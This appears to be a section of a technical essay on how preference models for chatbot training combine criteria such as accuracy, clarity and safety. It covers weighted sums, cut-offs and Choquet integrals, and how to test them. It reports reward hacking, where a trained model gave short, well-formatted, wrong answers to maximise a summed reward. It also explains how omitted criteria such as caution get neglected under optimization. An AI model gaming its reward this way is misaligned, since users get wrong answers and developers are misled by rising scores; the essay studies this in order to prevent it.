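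Repeating Kitch and Shah's analysis on chatbot answers would require human ratings on each criterion and overall human verdicts. HelpSteer2 contains the ratings, and a later release adds human choices between the same pairs of answers. Researchers could use them to check whether being clear helps an incorrect answer at all.

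## Choosing a combination rule for a preference model

Even if HelpSteer2's data showed how people combine criteria, a designer would still have to decide whether a model should combine them the same way.

### Prediction and endorsement

A preference model can predict the verdicts people give, or it can apply a standard they would endorse on reflection. Suppose raters average helpfulness and safety with equal weights. An answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety gets 0.70, and one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.65. A model that predicts these raters' verdicts has to prefer the first answer. A model with a safety cut-off at 0.5 rejects that answer, so it mispredicts the raters' preference.

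The cut-off may be the better choice anyway. A rater compares two answers to one question, while a developer sets a policy for millions of conversations, where even a rare harm will happen to someone. The victim may be a third party who never rated anything, such as someone a user wants help poisoning. Raters can also miss that an answer is dangerous. And people may not want an institution to copy their habits. Most of Irvine's participants averaged the elements of a legal claim, but the law requires the plaintiff to prove each one.

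There is also a good case for prediction. Anyone can check a prediction against new verdicts, whereas a developer who says that people would endorse a rule on reflection may only be describing their own opinion. For matters of taste, such as how formal an answer should be, it's hard to see any standard other than what readers like. Cut-offs also have a drawback, because a small measurement error near the cut-off can decide whether a user gets a useful answer or none. Raters' strong dislike of refusals suggests that this matters to them.

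Cousins and colleagues think that predicting behavior may be enough for an online recommender system, but they want models used in healthcare and sentencing to follow people's reasoning. Even a model that does so may follow a rule that people recognize as their own but wish they didn't use. To find out which rule people endorse, developers would have to ask them. They could show people answers whose ranking depends on whether the system uses a cut-off or an average, explain how each rule would affect all users, and ask which one the system should follow.

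*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests the reverse strategy of getting people to choose the way the learner assumes, for instance by training them. This can make the assumption more accurate, but choices people make after such training are weak evidence of what they wanted before it.

### How an accurate rule can fail under optimization

Suppose training can put one unit of effort into a chatbot's accuracy and clarity, and the degree on each criterion equals the effort spent on it. Three rules score the possible splits as follows:

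| Accuracy, clarity | 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × clarity | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | **0.60** | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.25** |
| 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is highest when all the effort goes into accuracy, which produces answers that are perfectly accurate but impossible to follow. The minimum and the product are highest when the effort is split evenly.

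The weighted sum and the minimum would be hard to tell apart on ordinary answers. If the degrees of accuracy and clarity are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two rules order 82% of random pairs the same way, and they will usually agree more often if accurate answers also tend to be clear. A weighted sum could therefore pass a test on existing answers even if people take the minimum. Training with it could then favor answers that those people would score zero.

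The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If people really use the weighted sum and the developer assumes the minimum, people get answers they score 0.50 instead of 0.60. The minimum still isn't a safe default, because a single badly measured criterion can then decide the whole score.

The damage also depends on how effort turns into quality. Early improvements are often the easiest. If each degree is the square root of the effort spent on it, the weighted sum is highest at about 0.83 for accuracy and 0.55 for clarity, while the minimum is highest at about 0.71 for both. The choice of rule still matters, but both criteria get some effort under either rule.

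Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar failure in practice. They trained a small language model on math problems and rewarded it with the sum of three scores, for accuracy, format and length. Over five training steps, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model increasingly gave short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which get 2 points out of 3. Its average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterwards. When they gave accuracy twice the weight of each of the other scores, the average after training was still only 45.9%.

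Unlike in the effort example, the sum did rank the right answers first, since a correct answer with good format and length gets 3 points, but training had trouble reaching them. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall near a bad output if that output's reward is above the model's starting average but below the best output's reward. The shortcut's 2 points fit that description. The paper also argues that other reward errors can help, so the share of pairs a rule misranks doesn't by itself show how much harm the rule will do.

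The fixed sum doesn't always fail. With a different training algorithm, the same sum left accuracy at 54.3%, and a second language model improved from 8.5% to 15.9%. Yuan and colleagues also trained models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together. For these criteria, a fixed sum did almost as well as their method (78.9 against 79.5 on average for the first model). Their method gives more weight to criteria that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving. It raised math accuracy to 60.7%, but they compared it only with other weighted sums, not with a minimum or a product.

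A designer who doesn't know which rule people use could train against several. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this with a set of plausible rewards, each sufficiently correlated with the true one. In the effort example, maximizing the lower of the weighted sum and the minimum leads to the even split.

### Mistakes about how people choose

A preference model also needs an assumption about how choices depend on preferences, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much harm a slightly wrong assumption can do. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

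Their first result is that, for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person departs from the learner's assumptions at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Their second result is that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit. In their experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward.

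The condition requires the log-probability of every possible choice to curve downward however one changes the reward's parameters. Even a Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of two criteria doesn't meet it. When someone compares X (0.9 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity) with Y (0.55 on both), raising accuracy's weight by 5 and clarity's by 7 leaves the probability of choosing X unchanged. A single comparison therefore can't distinguish the old weights from the new ones, although a varied collection can.

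In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the condition opaque and object to measuring errors by the distance between rewards. If one reward function gives 0.001 points for everything that another penalizes by 0.001, the two are very close but rank all behavior in opposite orders. Using a measure based on rankings, they conclude that very mild errors about how people behave can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This matters most when the aim is to learn what someone wants. They note that for imitation, the inferred preferences needn't be the real ones as long as they help reproduce the behavior.

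Both papers are about the step from preferences to behavior, so a wrong combination rule is an additional problem. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner can represent the true reward function. That assumption fails if people take the minimum and the learner fits a weighted sum. If the two degrees are again independent and evenly spread, the best weighted sum for someone who takes the minimum has equal weights and predicts five out of six random comparisons correctly. But in the effort example it gives every split the same score, including the two that this person scores zero.

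Learning the model of people from data doesn't remove the difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that there are always degenerate solutions when a learner looks for the simplest joint explanation of a person's preferences and way of choosing. For example, if someone keeps choosing Y, their choices are consistent with valuing clarity, but also with disliking clarity and consistently choosing badly.

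### Criteria that the model leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a system with limited resources that optimizes only some of the things people care about. In its example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement gets about 7.1 on each and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1.

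"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if a system optimizes an objective that omits some of the attributes people care about, and it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could take resources from an omitted attribute and use them to improve a measured one. The proof covers any continuous objective that strictly increases with each measured attribute. The minimum doesn't meet this condition, but the same argument works if the freed resources improve all the measured attributes at once. A stricter combination rule therefore doesn't protect a criterion that the model leaves out.

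Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may be harmless if the omitted attributes can't fall very far. They also propose either preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes or updating its objective regularly. The second seems more practical for a chatbot because developers can collect new ratings after each round of training and add any criteria that have gotten worse.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system's behavior depends partly on its measured reward and partly on what its developer wants. Suppose accuracy, clarity and caution each have a true weight of 1, and the reward gives accuracy and clarity weights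 of 0.9 each but omits caution. If the reward and the developer's goals count equally, the effective weights are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. If quality is again the square root of effort, caution gets 12% of the effort instead of the third it would get under the true weights.

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight a *distortion index* and suggest computing it before release. That requires knowing how much people care about each criterion, which is what a preference model is meant to estimate. The index can also mislead. In this example, accuracy gets 44% of the effort, more than its fair share of a third. Yet its index is 0.95, and Wang and Huang take a value below 1 to mean that a measured criterion gets too little effort.

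### The Choquet integral

The model class limits which rules a designer can discover. Weighted sums can't represent interactions between criteria, while neural networks can represent almost any. The *Choquet integral* is a compromise that extends the weighted average by giving a weight to each *set* of criteria.

With accuracy $x$ and clarity $y$, the set of both criteria has weight 1. Let $a$ be the weight of accuracy alone and $c$ the weight of clarity alone, both between 0 and 1. The score is

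$$C(x, y) = \begin{cases} y + a\,(x - y) & \text{if } x \ge y,\\ x + c\,(y - x) & \text{if } y > x. \end{cases}$$

An answer thus gets full credit for the level it reaches on both criteria, and partial credit for anything beyond that on its better one. Suppose $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.2$. X gets $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, and its mirror image, with 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity, gets $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. Y beats them both with 0.55. It couldn't do that under a weighted average, where $a$ and $c$ add up to 1. If they add up to less than 1, the criteria complement each other, and if they add up to more, each can partly replace the other. Setting $a = c = 0$ gives the minimum, and $a = c = 1$ gives the maximum.

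Some formulas that fitted people's ratings belong to this family, or nearly do. The weighted average of the lower and the higher degree, which Gediga and colleagues recommend for individuals, is the case $a = c$. Douven's formula for blue vases is roughly $0.80b + 0.03v + 0.17bv$. Replacing $bv$ with $\min(b, v)$ turns it into a Choquet integral with weights of 0.80 for blue and 0.03 for vase, and changes the score by at most about 0.04. But a Choquet integral never falls below the lowest degree, so it can't reproduce the low ratings people gave to green circles that were mediocre in both shape and color.

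A full Choquet integral for $n$ criteria needs $2^n - 2$ weights, or 1,022 for ten criteria. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) recommends the pairwise version as a compromise between the full integral and a weighted sum. According to *RIGA* (2023), a paper on an interactive search method, the pairwise version has $(n^2 + n)/2$ values, which makes 55 for ten criteria. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) write it as a weighted sum of the single degrees, the minimum of each pair and the maximum of each pair, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The example above becomes $0.3x + 0.2y + 0.5\min(x, y)$. They trained two layers of such integrals to classify images and got about the same accuracy as other interpretable methods, so the form is practical to train, though their data don't cover preferences.

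Because the pairwise Choquet integral includes interactions only between pairs of criteria, it can't represent even the minimum of three criteria. The minimum gives zero to each of the three answers that are perfect on two criteria and get zero on the other, but any pairwise Choquet integral gives these answers an average score of at least 1/3.

### What the models can express and how much data they need

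The table compares the models for ten criteria, with five levels per curve, one condition feature in the conditional model, two inputs at each junction in the tree, and one hidden layer of 32 units in the network.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Can represent | Can't represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | fixed trade-offs | cut-offs, interactions |
| Additive curves | 40 | cut-offs, diminishing returns, products | preferences that reverse when a shared level changes |
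| Conditional additive model | 184 | trade-offs that depend on one criterion | interactions among the other nine |
| Pairwise Choquet integral | 55 | pairs that complement or replace each other | scores below the lowest degree, the minimum of three or more |
| Nested tree | 18, plus the shape of the tree | different rules within and between groups | interactions that cut across the groups |
| Neural network on the ten scores | 384 | nearly any rule that scores each answer | preferences that go in a circle |

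A rule with few numbers to learn can still be difficult to learn. The tree has few numbers, but ten criteria can be arranged in it in about 34 million ways. The Choquet integral has only 55 numbers because it takes the degrees as given and assumes they share a common scale. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) explains that learning the curves and the weights together is a difficult optimization problem because a search can get stuck on a poor solution.

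Flexible models can also more easily fit a rule that the person isn't using. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of options that a model can sort into "accept" and "reject" in every possible way. With ten criteria, a weighted sum with a threshold has a VC dimension of 11. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani show in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral* that the full Choquet integral has a VC dimension of at least 252 and at most 1,024. There are 252 ways to meet exactly five of ten yes-or-no criteria, and the integral can accept any selection of them by giving each accepted combination its own weight. It would therefore fit a person's judgments of those 252 options perfectly even if they were random.

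Their results put the VC dimension of the pairwise version between 45 and 56, so limiting the interactions to pairs removes most of this flexibility. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani note that the VC dimension describes a worst case, and that many models with a high one predict well in practice if the training discourages complicated solutions. Still, 300 choices from one person give only about five for each parameter in a pairwise Choquet integral.

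A simple additive model can represent a safety cut-off with a curve that subtracts so many points below the cut-off that no other merit can make up for them. The designer can set that part of the curve by hand, because people endorse the cut-off, and fit the rest to people's choices.

### Testing a rule before and after optimization

To test the candidate rules, experimenters first need options on which the rules disagree. The 0.6/0.4 weighted sum and the minimum disagree on only 18% of random pairs, so an experimenter would need about 110 random pairs to get 20 informative ones. It's more efficient to compute each rule's predictions for a large pool of answers and show people mostly the pairs on which they disagree. Experimenters could create uneven answers by inserting a serious mistake into a clear explanation, but they would still need separate ratings of each criterion, since the mistake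 may also make the answer less clear.

The next step is to fit a model to each person's choices before pooling the data, as Cousins and colleagues did with the kidney choices. If there are too few choices per person, the experimenter can let each person's weights vary around a group average, but should check whether one group of people uses cut-offs and another makes trade-offs. If a deployed model has to give each option the same score for all users, the designer also needs a rule for combining people's scores. Averaging them would let a large benefit to some users offset harm to others.

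The experimenter should then compare the model's accuracy on new choices with the person's own consistency, using repeated pairs. The share of repeated answers that match isn't itself the limit on accuracy. Suppose a person gives the same answer twice on a share $r$ of pairs and is equally consistent on all of them. The best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2},$$

which is 89% if $r$ is 80%. The second answer is as noisy as the first, so the two match less often than either matches the person's usual choice. It's best to calculate the limit separately for the informative pairs, since easy pairs can hide a large gap. If an additive model reaches the limit there, the choices give no reason to use anything more complicated. If it falls short, the designer can try pairwise interactions next.

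Passing these tests on ordinary answers isn't enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error rare in a model's original outputs can become common just from selecting the highest-scoring ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which a reward looks predictive in the training data, but optimizing it lowers the share of outputs that people accept.

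Developers can look for this before any training. They can generate 4, 16 and 64 answers to each prompt, pick the one that the preference model scores highest, and have people judge it without seeing the score. If the score keeps rising with the number of answers while people's verdicts level off or fall, the model is rewarding something that people don't value. Developers should repeat the check on the trained chatbot and look at each criterion separately, because in the math experiment by Yuan and colleagues the problem showed up in the accuracy score but not in the total. Raters should also be free to mention problems that the criteria don't cover, since scores on the existing criteria can't show that one is missing.

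### Whether a large network makes the choice unnecessary

One could object that designers needn't choose a rule. A neural network can compute the minimum of two degrees with two hidden units, and a large one can approximate almost any rule. A reward model that takes the whole answer as input can also respond to criteria that nobody thought to list. Trained on enough human choices, it should learn whatever rule people use.

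This is a good argument for prediction on answers like those in the training data. But if a weighted sum and a minimum agree on nearly all the training pairs, two networks can fit those pairs equally well and still give opposite ratings to an answer that is perfectly accurate but completely unclear. Optimization can easily produce such answers. A larger network doesn't remove the problem, because it has more ways to fit the same data. Collecting people's choices about such answers would help a network as much as it would help a simple model, so the test pairs matter whichever one the designer picks.

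A larger model doesn't supply missing information. The theorem on omitted attributes applies to any objective that leaves something out, however complicated it is. A network that reads the whole text can learn to score caution highly only if raters notice caution and reward it. It also needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices, usually the Bradley–Terry formula. A network that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce the trade-offs they make between safety and helpfulness, even those the raters wouldn't endorse.

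As with rubrics, designers can use a large model to score the criteria and an explicit rule to combine the scores, with cut-offs where people endorse them. They can then train an unrestricted network on the same verdicts as a benchmark. If the network predicts people's choices better on pairs where combination rules disagree, either the explicit rule is wrong or the list of criteria is incomplete. Adding the network's score as an extra criterion would help to tell which. If it improves predictions even among answers with identical scores on the other criteria, something is missing from the list.
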